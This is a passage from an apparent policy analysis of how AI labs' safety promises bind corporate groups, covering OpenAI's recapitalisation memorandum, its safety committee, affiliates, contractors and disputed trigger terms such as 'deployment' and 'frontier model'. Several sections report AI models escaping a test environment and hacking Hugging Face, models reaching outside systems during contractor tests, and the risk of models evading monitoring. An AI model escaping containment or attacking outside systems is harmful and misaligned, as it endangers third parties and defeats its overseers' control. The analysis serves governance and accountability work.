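Paragraph 2 preserves the nonprofit's control "so long as" it holds the Class N stock, and lets the nonprofit's own board decide whether to give up that stock. If the board gave up the stock, it would lose the power to appoint the company's directors, and every veto in paragraph 7 would lapse.

The paragraphs on the SSC do not depend on the Class N stock in the same way, but they might be of little use without it. The committee's authority covers the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates". If the nonprofit owned only a quarter of the company's ordinary stock and could no longer choose the company's directors, it would have trouble calling the company a controlled affiliate. The committee would then have to rely solely on its contract with the company.

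A board might give up the stock for money. Investors would presumably pay a lot for a normal company, and the directors could argue that spending the proceeds on medical research would do more good than keeping an oversight role they seldom used. OpenAI's December 2024 plan relied on a similar trade. But paragraph 5 restates the directors' duties to the mission and the public, and the attorneys general could sue if the board sold control too cheaply or for the wrong reasons.

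The memorandum leaves the decision to give up the Class N stock with the board and doesn't require the attorney general to approve the transfer. There is a good reason not to ban the transfer outright. The Charter promises to help a safety-conscious rival that nears AGI first, and to keep that promise the nonprofit might have to hand over or wind down the company, which an absolute ban could prevent. But requiring the attorney general's approval would have left that option open too.

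The protection of the nonprofit's own mission has a similar gap. Paragraph 3 says the mission "will remain its mission as of the Recapitalization", which, read literally, fixes it only on that day. The list of changes that need 21 days' notice includes the company's mission but not the nonprofit's. Delaware's summary is a little firmer, since it describes the mission as remaining in place after the recapitalisation. Even if the mission changed, charity law would probably keep existing assets dedicated to the old purpose.

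### Moving the work to another company

In the simplest exit, Lab X gave its model to Lab Y, a sister company that had promised nothing. This would be harder at OpenAI, because paragraph 9 gives the SSC oversight of "model development and deployment" across the nonprofit's controlled affiliates. A model moved from one subsidiary to another would still be under the committee's oversight. Paragraph 8 protects against replacing the committee with a new one under another name, because the rule on what directors may consider also applies to "any successor committee".

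However, the memorandum doesn't define control, so a joint venture in which OpenAI held 40% might or might not count as a controlled affiliate. Microsoft certainly isn't one, and it has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. If the committee halted a release, OpenAI would have to withhold the model, but it is unclear whether Microsoft could release a version it had already received, because the companies have not published the licence's full terms.

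The memorandum also has no general successor clause, which would bind whoever takes over the business or the work. The nonprofit could refuse to approve a sale unless the buyer adopted the same safety promises, but the memorandum doesn't require it to. A buyer who got the nonprofit's consent without that condition would acquire the models without being bound by any of the 28 paragraphs. The main protection is therefore the nonprofit's consent under paragraph 7, but most of the people who would decide whether to give it would also have negotiated the sale for the company.

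### Leaving California

When the deal closed, Bonta announced that he had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The actual promise is weaker, because paragraph 1 makes it subject to the nonprofit board's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties under Delaware law. The company's directors have to weigh stockholders' financial interests on most questions, so they could plausibly argue that their duties favored moving to a cheaper or friendlier state.

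A move would not achieve much by itself, though. California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, and the nonprofit has agreed to have disputes about the memorandum heard in San Francisco wherever it is based. Jennings's authority comes from the nonprofit's incorporation in Delaware, which does not depend on its offices. OpenAI would need to get away from both states to escape both regulators. (The memorandum requires notice before a headquarters moves but not before the nonprofit reincorporates elsewhere. Delaware's requirement of advance notice of significant governance changes would probably catch that.)

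### What counts as safety and security

A company could still read its duties narrowly without relocating or changing its charter. Paragraph 11 of the memorandum deals well with one version of this. It lets the SSC require safeguards or halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". At Lab X, the matter ended when the company declared its tests inconclusive and said that its model hadn't crossed threshold T, but OpenAI's committee could accept such a claim and still stop the release.

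But paragraph 11 names only the release of a model as something the committee can halt. A lab can do harm before release, while it trains a model, tests it or uses it in-house. Paragraph 9 more broadly requires a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Whether this right covers stopping a training run depends on what those words mean.

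Neither the memorandum nor the company's charter defines "safety and security issues". *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy, 2026) raises this as a risk for investors, who can't tell which decisions the nonprofit controls. The missing definition matters more for paragraph 8, which requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not profit, on those issues. On all other questions, they balance the mission against profit, as at any public benefit corporation.

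Paragraph 8 gives a partial definition, counting everything the SSC does as a safety and security matter. That helps once a question has reached the committee, but not if someone at the company classes it as engineering or scheduling and it never gets there. A decision to bring a launch forward by a month, for example, could be classed either way. Not For Private Gain asks whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, and in its November 2025 statement the coalition regretted that the mission-only rule did not expressly cover lobbying.

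The answer is probably in two unpublished documents: the nonprofit board's resolution of 15 September 2024, which set out the committee's powers, and the contract between the nonprofit and the company. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, so he can check whether the company is reading the phrase narrowly, but the public can't. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the relevant passages, which seem unlikely to reveal any commercial secrets.

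### The committee's first year

The best evidence that the SSC uses its powers comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused delays many other times, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain therefore marks OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which models he meant, or when and why the committee intervened.

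The testimony is some evidence that the committee has power in practice, since one that existed only on paper would not have delayed anything. But the company accepted both delays without argument, so they don't show what would happen if the committee blocked a product that investors were waiting for. In 2023 the board was able to dismiss Altman, but it could not make the dismissal last once people resisted.

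The committee also seems to have very little help. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign of staff assigned to oversee the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking. The paper calls OpenAI potentially noncompliant with paragraph 13, which requires the company to give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. But the fault may lie with the committee if it hasn't asked for them.

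The company's duty depends on what the nonprofit reasonably requires, and if the two disagree, paragraph 13 lets the nonprofit's board decide. So if the committee lacks staff, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit has not used its power to ask for any, rather than that the company has broken its promise.

At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research. He said that the company does the research and "ensures safety", while the nonprofit makes grants. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders have forgotten what they agreed to. But Taylor was answering a question about research, and an organization can oversee safety without doing the research itself.

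### Overlapping boards

Because the boards overlap, the nonprofit's directors supervise themselves. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success together. Paragraph 21 provides for annual training on directors' duties to each board, which seems a mild remedy for a conflict involving hundreds of billions of dollars.

Paragraph 14 required a second director, besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades from a group of critics, accepts that this met the requirement but dismisses the timing as public relations, because the appointment came a few weeks before the deadline and soon after a scandal. This criticism gives OpenAI too little credit for its choice. Paragraph 14 refers to a "current"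 director, so OpenAI could have complied by moving one of its existing directors off the company's board instead of bringing in a specialist.

The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, but under paragraph 15 the company's board decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their judgment. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card* cites a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, held personal stakes. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. None of this proves a breach, because these directors sit on the board that decides whether such interests are a conflict.

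### The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) knew about earlier escapes, and whether the company considered only the mission when it resumed testing after those escapes.

OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company later paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a real competitive cost. That is some evidence that OpenAI will give up money for safety, though it is unclear whether the committee had any part in the decision.

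California's attorney general served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, and his office said the company had still not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In paragraph 18 of the memorandum, OpenAI had promised him quarterly meetings with senior managers and timely information about operations. Either the meetings did not produce what he wanted, or he wanted it in a form he could use in court.

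CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta is asking for money and a court order against the practices, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* from Sostav, a Russian trade site relaying an American report. Neither report mentions a claim under the memorandum. The laws Bonta is using apply to any business, so OpenAI can't escape them by changing who holds its Class N stock, and he does not have to prove what "safety and security" means. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that it will keep working with his office.

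### The missing annual report

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires OpenAI to publish a report at least once a year demonstrating its progress toward the mission. Not For Private Gain had seen none by September 2026 but expected the first soon, since the restructuring closed in late October 2025. News coverage up to the start of December does not mention one. The memorandum gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue that it has until the end of the year. On the natural reading, though, the report is late unless it was published unnoticed.

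The report's content matters more than its date. The coalition wants it to describe how the SSC used its authority, what resources it received, and when managers told it about safety incidents. The memorandum doesn't require any of that, so a report about medical grants and free ChatGPT accounts might well satisfy paragraph 17.

### What a public offering would do to the Class N stock

OpenAI has not yet published a prospectus, and Altman has suggested that it probably won't list its shares before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. Selling ordinary shares to the public would not in itself affect the Class N stock. Bracy and Aguilar point out that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board.

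The stake does protect the directors the nonprofit appoints, however, because other stockholders need a two-thirds vote to remove one. If every share has one vote and the nonprofit opposes the removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it today. If new shares diluted the nonprofit to 15%, about 78% would be enough. The nonprofit would still appoint the replacements, but investors could keep removing directors they considered too cautious.

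Companies also usually adopt a new charter when they list, which is when the Class N stock would be most vulnerable. Investors may want the nonprofit's rights weakened, and bankers may say the shares will sell for more without those rights. The nonprofit's board would have to consent, and the attorney general would get his 21 days. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will survive the offering, and to publish any approval the nonprofit gives. According to the Economic Security Project, a separate group of critics asked Bonta in May to review, before the listing, whether the nonprofit's governance and its compliance with the memorandum were adequate.

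A listing would also mean that more stockholders could enforce the mission. Under Delaware's public benefit corporation statute, stockholders can sue over how directors balance profit and public benefit only if together they hold at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion of stock. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. A charity or a group of worried employees could afford that, but so could a hedge fund that thought the directors gave too much weight to the mission.

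## Whom does a lab's safety framework bind within a corporate group?

The safety frameworks of the largest AI developers mostly promise what "we" will do, without defining the word. Read narrowly, such a promise covers only the company that published it, so a parent, a sister company or a newly bought business could do the same work without the promised safeguards. When work has moved from one company to another, published assurances have done little to constrain it, though outsiders kept some control where the move needed their agreement.

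### Who "we" are

The table compares OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP, version 3.4), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026).

| Framework | Who makes the promises | Which other parts of the group appear |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "OpenAI", with one subsidiary responsible under California law and another in the EU | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which sees material updates |
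| Anthropic | "Anthropic" | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, but no parent, subsidiary or acquired business |
| Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind as publisher, though the definitions refer to Google | Everything outside Google counts as external |
| Meta | "Meta" | The research lab FAIR, and the teams behind Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp |

OpenAI is the most exact of the four. OpenAI makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with California's SB 53, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. A regulator therefore knows which company to pursue. But the assignment covers legal duties, and OpenAI also makes promises that go beyond them. Those are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. If OpenAI moved a model to a third subsidiary,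 neither of the two named companies would obviously answer for what that subsidiary did. (The California memorandum does better here, because the committee's oversight extends to the nonprofit's "controlled affiliates".)

Meta's wording is broad. A promise by Meta automatically covers its divisions, because they aren't separate legal entities. WhatsApp has its own company, so the promise doesn't automatically cover it. Meta does name WhatsApp in a list of products and describes a mandatory risk review for new launches "across the company", which supports reading the framework as covering WhatsApp. But the list comes from a passage about where Meta has used AI, and it doesn't define whom the framework binds.

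Google DeepMind applies different safeguards depending partly on whether it releases a model outside Google. It defines an external deployment as a release to "entities outside of Google" and an internal one as a release restricted to Google employees. If a model could help someone misuse biology or chemistry, for example, the company requires deployment safeguards only when the deployment is external.

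Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind. If Google DeepMind gave such a model to Isomorphic, that would be an external deployment on the plain wording, and the safeguards would apply. If Alphabet then merged Isomorphic into Google, the same scientists could use the same model as an internal deployment, and the requirement for safeguards would disappear without any amendment to the framework. This exit is unusual because it works by merging two companies, whereas Lab X escaped by moving its model to a separate one.

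Google DeepMind identifies frontier models partly by whether they match or exceed "other Google models", so it is unclear whether its framework would cover a dangerous model that Isomorphic trained for itself.

Some capability thresholds also depend on the company's boundaries. Google DeepMind's highest threshold for automated research is reached when a model can do the work of any team at Google that is improving AI. One of Anthropic's two alternative tests is whether its models could replace "our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive cost. If a much larger company absorbed Anthropic and its researchers joined a combined staff, someone would have to decide whether "our" still meant the original team or now meant the combined staff, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

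Labs differ in how clearly they name who settles such questions. Meta gives decisions on deployment to its Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk, and Anthropic gives questions of interpretation to its Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind says only that "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review an updated framework. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin". That is fair, and in a reorganisation it leaves outsiders unable to tell which body was supposed to object.

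### A parent absorbs the lab

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. It merged with X, his social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, took over the combined business in February 2026. xAI had published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and a fuller one that August, so it already had a framework when SpaceX became its owner.

CNBC reported in August 2025, from Nevada records, that xAI had given up its PBC status by May 2024, before either merger, so the mergers did not cause the loss. xAI made the change quietly while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose, and one of his lawyers still described xAI as a PBC in a court filing a year later.

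Keeping the status might not have helped much after the takeover, because SpaceX's directors would have had no duties under it, and the only stockholder left to sue xAI's directors over it would have been SpaceX.

Whether xAI's safety framework binds SpaceX after a takeover depends on the form of the takeover. If xAI survives as a subsidiary, SpaceX can hire its researchers and train the next model in its own name without being bound by xAI's commitments. If SpaceX merges xAI into itself, it takes on those commitments, provided they were legally binding on xAI.

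A new parent rarely needs such manoeuvres, however, because it chooses the subsidiary's directors, who can rewrite the policy unless someone outside has a veto. The useful step is for the buyer to adopt the lab's framework in its own name and make its own officers responsible for it. That would also settle what happens to the framework if the lab later loses its name and stops being a separate company.

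### The work moves to a sister company

DeepMind's health business is the clearest case of a promise that failed to keep one company's work separate from the rest of its corporate group. In 2015 DeepMind, then a separate London company within Alphabet, began working on an app called Streams with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS). The app alerted doctors to patients with acute kidney injury. The hospitals gave DeepMind access to the records of about 1.6 million patients to build and test the app. In 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law in doing so.

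Many people worried that Google would get the patient records. In 2016 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, promised that patient data would never be linked or associated with Google's accounts, products or services. DeepMind also appointed a panel of independent reviewers to scrutinise its health work and publish reports.

In its June 2018 report, the panel asked how far DeepMind Health could protect itself if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and how much a new chief executive could change. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google's new health division. The panel was wound up, and the reason given was that a body designed for a British company did not suit a global one.

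DeepMind replied to critics that the hospitals still controlled the data and that nothing would move to Google without their consent. This was a real protection, but it didn't answer the complaint, because the assurance had been about Google's products and Streams was about to become one. Julia Powles, a legal scholar who had studied the Royal Free arrangement, argued that DeepMind was doing exactly what it had promised never to do. She seems right on the wording of the promise, even if no Google employee ever matched a patient to a search history.

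The contracts gave more protection than the assurance. DeepMind could not transfer its hospital agreements on its own, so each NHS trust had to decide whether to deal with Google. By September 2019 most had agreed, and one, Yeovil in south-west England, had declined. Patients did not get to choose, and the panel that might have represented them no longer existed.

An AI lab's safety framework is usually more like Suleyman's assurance than the hospitals' contracts, because the company doesn't need a counterparty's consent before moving the work. Dissolving the review panel also removed the people best placed to judge the move. A panel created to oversee one company can do little about that company's successor unless the panel's appointment survives the reorganisation.

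### A partner deploys the model

Under its alliance with OpenAI, Microsoft could release OpenAI's models to users itself, but a promise made by OpenAI bound only OpenAI. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. In principle, this solved the problem, because both companies took part in the same review.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine with users in India, without the joint board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology. It later acknowledged that a small test had mixed in results from the model, and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand.

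OpenAI's nonprofit board had been slow to learn how a partner was using its most powerful model, and it found out through a chance conversation. The journalist Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025) that one director heard about the missing approval from an employee in a hallway, on the way out of a six-hour board meeting.

If the joint board's rules covered such small tests, this was closer to a breach than to an exit. There is no sign that it seriously hurt anyone. It matters because the board had no way to stop a partner that already had the model, so review depended on Microsoft choosing to ask for it.

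Current frameworks differ in how they treat partners. Google DeepMind counts any release to an outside entity as an external deployment, which would cover the handover to a partner before the partner released anything. Anthropic requires its Responsible Scaling Officer to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships)" for consistency with the RSP. This timing is sensible because a lab has more leverage before it signs than afterwards. But the RSP doesn't require the partner to accept Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic decides which contracts are major.

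OpenAI takes a model's "release and distribution strategy" into account when it chooses safeguards. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models that OpenAI "has deployed externally", but it does not define "deploy" or mention deploying partners. If OpenAI gave a model to a partner under contract, and only the partner offered it to the public, OpenAI could argue that the partner had deployed it. The better reading is that the handover was itself a deployment. OpenAI could remove the doubt with a definition like Google DeepMind's.

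### The group buys another company

An acquisition raises the questions of whether the buyer's framework covers the acquired unit and whether the unit's own promises still apply. Most frameworks seem to be written as if the lab trained all its models itself.

Meta promises a report on risks and safeguards for each release of a frontier model. It lists as examples a new model trained from scratch and a significant change to "one of our existing released models". If Meta bought a smaller company with a capable model already on the market and kept selling that model unchanged, the model would fit neither example, and there might be no new release to trigger the duty. Meta could still choose to report on the model, because it allows itself to publish a report at any other time it thinks appropriate.

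Anthropic's approach would probably cover a model that the company bought after the seller had deployed it, but not until the next scheduled report. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of "Anthropic's models and actions", and each report covers every model that is publicly deployed on a given date. A bought model would presumably become one of Anthropic's, so the next report would include it even if no one classified the purchase as a release. Anthropic also has a duty to analyse a significantly more capable model outside that schedule, but this duty applies when Anthropic deploys the model, and the seller would already have deployed this one.

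SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, raises the question of whether a framework written for SpaceX's or xAI's models also covers the models Cursor has trained. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face raises a different problem, because Hugging Face mainly hosts models that other people have made. Even a generous reading of "our models" would leave most of those out, so a lab's framework would have little effect on the platform. The promises that matter there are the platform's rules on what people may upload and who may download it, which a new owner can normally change.

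A company's promises can change after it is bought. WhatsApp had told its users that it collected little data about them, and when Facebook bought it in 2014, both companies said that its approach to privacy would not change. The US Federal Trade Commission warned them that WhatsApp still had to honour its promises. In 2016, WhatsApp changed its terms so that it could share users' phone numbers with Facebook, and gave existing users a limited chance to refuse some uses of this data.

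WhatsApp's new owner, Facebook, had the promise amended, so nobody needed to argue that it had stopped binding WhatsApp. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying during the merger review that it couldn't reliably match accounts on the two services automatically, although its staff knew this was possible. Facebook's statement to the regulator proved costlier than WhatsApp's promise to its users. In an AI purchase, a promise about existing safety policies could likewise carry more weight if the buyer made it to a regulator to get the deal approved.

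### A contractor runs the tests

In 2026, models from several labs reached outside systems during tests the labs ran with a contractor. A contractor that only tests other companies' models has little reason to publish a frontier safety framework, so it matters whether each lab's own framework covered the tests.

On paper, Google DeepMind would treat giving a model to a contractor as an external deployment, because the contractor is outside Google. But it has a lighter procedure for small private releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For these, it may skip its usual assessment of dangerous capabilities if the responsible governance body judges that the release would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.

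That exception makes sense when the danger is a user with bad intentions, because the lab can choose its testers carefully. It is less reassuring when the model itself might break into other computers, because it could then harm many people even if few have access to it. In that case, the contractor's network controls matter more than its trustworthiness.

Who is bound under Anthropic's policy depends on the model's status. The phrase "Anthropic's models and actions" is broad enough to cover a test on someone else's computers. But the duty to report on particular models covers only publicly deployed models and some internally deployed ones. An unreleased model running at a contractor is not publicly deployed, and whether it is internally deployed is debatable. Anthropic mentions contractors only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which include controls on what employees and contractors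 can do with highly capable models.

OpenAI treats contractors as personnel, so it screens and trains them along with employees. Its listed security measures also include running models in a sandbox (an isolated environment) with outgoing connections restricted by default. The natural reading is that this promise applies wherever an OpenAI model runs. Read more narrowly, it covers only OpenAI's own systems, and an outside testing company counts as a supplier rather than personnel. OpenAI's framework allows for independent evaluators but doesn't specify what security they must have.

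Whatever the framework covers, a victim can still bring a claim against a lab under ordinary law for what its model does. But these gaps mean that a lab could hand its riskiest tests to an outside firm and truthfully say it had followed its published policy. Labs could fix this in their contracts by requiring contractors to meet the same isolation and reporting standards as the lab's own staff, and to let the lab inspect the test environment before a model runs in it. Publishing those requirements would let outsiders check whose rules had failed.

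## Can a company keep a promise's words and avoid its trigger?

A company can escape a safety promise by deciding that an event is not the kind the promise covers, as Lab X did when it called a release to two million people a "research preview". The argument is always about a trigger term, a word such as "deploy" or "frontier model" that determines whether the duty applies. Google and OpenAI have both relied on such readings since early 2025, and Anthropic rewrote a definition days before it had to meet it. No court or regulator is known to have ruled on any of these cases.

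### "Deployment" and Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess a frontier model's risks "before deploying" it, to report the results publicly, and to explain how outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment. Google had also joined a White House pledge in July 2023 to publish reports on significant new models when it released the models to the public.

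On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free. It advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Fortune, 2025), but published no model card, a developer's description of how it built and tested a model. Nine days later Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental". On 16 April Google offered essentially the same model as a "preview" and published a six-page card. The dates come from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

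Google seems to have interpreted its reporting duties as beginning at a later, more settled stage. According to Fortune, it called the suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate" and promised a fuller technical report with the final version. Critics held that deployment happened on the day the public got access. They have the better argument, because anyone who wanted to misuse the model could do so from 25 March, whatever Google called the release. A safety report that arrives 22 days later can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime.

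But the Seoul text supports Google more than its critics usually admit. Google had promised to assess risks before deployment, and it said it had run internal tests before the release. The commitments set no deadline for publishing the results, so PauseAI accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of that commitment. It says Google "explicitly violated" only the promise to explain the role of outsiders, because Google would not tell reporters whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google can't justify that silence by arguing that an experimental release isn't a "deployment", since the label has no bearing on who tested the model.

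The British government avoided a public quarrel with Google. When a member of parliament asked it in July 2025 to assess Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (Clark (2025), in *Google*). The next month, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

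Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute was among those who had checked Gemini 2.5. But it confirmed that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release, so the institute could not have influenced Google's decision to release it.

The parliamentarians' definition would settle the Gemini dispute, but it counts a model as deployed only if the public can access it. A lab that adopted it could use a dangerous model internally for a year, or give a few business partners access, without having deployed the model under that definition.

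### "Frontier model" and GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card, its name for a model card. The next day it published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, and promised in the accompanying post to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". When TechCrunch asked about the missing card, a spokesperson said that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model" (AllSides, 2025).

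According to Nolan, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. On this reading, the frontier is set by the company's own best models. A company with two product lines could then release new versions of the slightly weaker one for years without reporting on them, even if each was more dangerous than the previous year's best model. GPT-4.1 already outperformed some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming.

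OpenAI's practice had been broader. The post lists earlier models whose findings OpenAI had published, including o3-mini, a small model, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had at first described as not a frontier model. Readers of that list could reasonably have expected a system card for GPT-4.1.

There is a sensible argument for OpenAI's position, since a weaker model should add little danger if the lab has already tested and safeguarded a stronger one. But this holds only if the new model is weaker in the ways that matter and has equally good safeguards, which a company would normally show in a system card. The two stronger models that OpenAI named came out two days after GPT-4.1, so users could not have compared them at the launch. In May OpenAI put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page, but it never issued a system card.

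OpenAI's Preparedness Framework avoids part of this problem by covering any deployment with "a plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous capability level that OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address, even if the model isn't the company's best. But when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, makes the final decision. Outsiders have no part in it, and OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the group's reasons for leaving a model out.

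### Conditions on safeguards and GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a dispute over the wording of a safety commitment carried legal risk for the first time. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability, the level at which a model could remove existing bottlenecks to large cyberattacks. California's SB 53 had taken effect the month before, so a large developer that broke its own safety framework now risked a penalty. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed OpenAI had broken its framework.

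The dispute is about one table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires for models with High cyber capability, including safeguards "against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". These protect against a model that acts on aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. That column contains no exception. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI wrote that a model could escape its monitoring if it had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

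OpenAI reads the second column as a condition on the first, so that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the misalignment safeguards. It told Nolan that the wording was ambiguous and that it had clarified its intent in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said that the model lacked long-range autonomy, based on tests and the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

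A careful reader found the wording unclear long before anyone had a stake in this model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published when the framework came out in April 2025, calls it an improvement on the previous version but "underspecified". The post's summary of what each level requires lists misalignment safeguards for High cyber models, but adds the word "probably". This supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear, but OpenAI also had ten months to clarify it before the release and did so only in the system card of the model that benefited.

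Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. It lists kinds of claim that could show a model is safe from misalignment, including that the model cannot act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should argue lack of autonomy in its safeguards report, with evidence and stated limitations, rather than use it as a reason to set the requirement aside. The practical difference may have been small this time, since the Safety Advisory Group considered the question and OpenAI published its conclusion.

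The choice of reading matters most when nobody can measure the condition. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project adds that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The critics' reading requires a lab that is unsure about autonomy to install the safeguards, while OpenAI's reading lets it go without them. OpenAI was more cautious about the cyber threshold. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says the company applied the safeguards for cyber misuse even though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached High.

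California's attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. The state filed a lawsuit in November, but its reported claims concern the attack on Hugging Face.

### Insiders and Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

A developer can also narrow the safeguard instead of the event that requires it. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic created for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Half of the standard concerns security, because a thief who copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could run it without Anthropic's filters. Anthropic had listed its own employees among the potential thieves the standard should stop.

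On 14 May 2025 Anthropic published version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which removed "sophisticated insiders" from that list. The phrase covers people who have or can get lasting access to systems that process model weights. On 22 May the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections for the first time.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had lowered its standard at the last minute in order to meet it. Anthropic presented the change as minor, but Greenblatt was not sure it was, because the company had not said how many employees had this kind of access or which systems counted. If the exception covered a dozen engineers, it was small and applied to the people who are hardest to guard against. But if it covered half the technical staff, the standard no longer protected the weights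 from most of the employees who might realistically steal them.

This was an amendment, since Anthropic published the new text and recorded the change in its log, which made it more open than a private reinterpretation would have been. But the standard kept its name, and the public had known for a year and a half that ASL-3 was what Anthropic would require of a dangerous model. When Anthropic announced on 22 May that it had met the standard, it could have said that the standard had become easier to meet eight days earlier. Without that statement, readers of the announcement would have had to compare two versions of a long document to find out.

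Anthropic's change was probably reasonable as security policy. Even governments struggle to stop trusted staff from stealing secrets, and some of the controls Anthropic announced, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems, would hinder an insider as well as a hacker. As with the February 2026 rewrite, the timing makes it unclear whether the company corrected an impractical promise or ran out of time to keep it.

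### OpenAI's two frameworks and internal use

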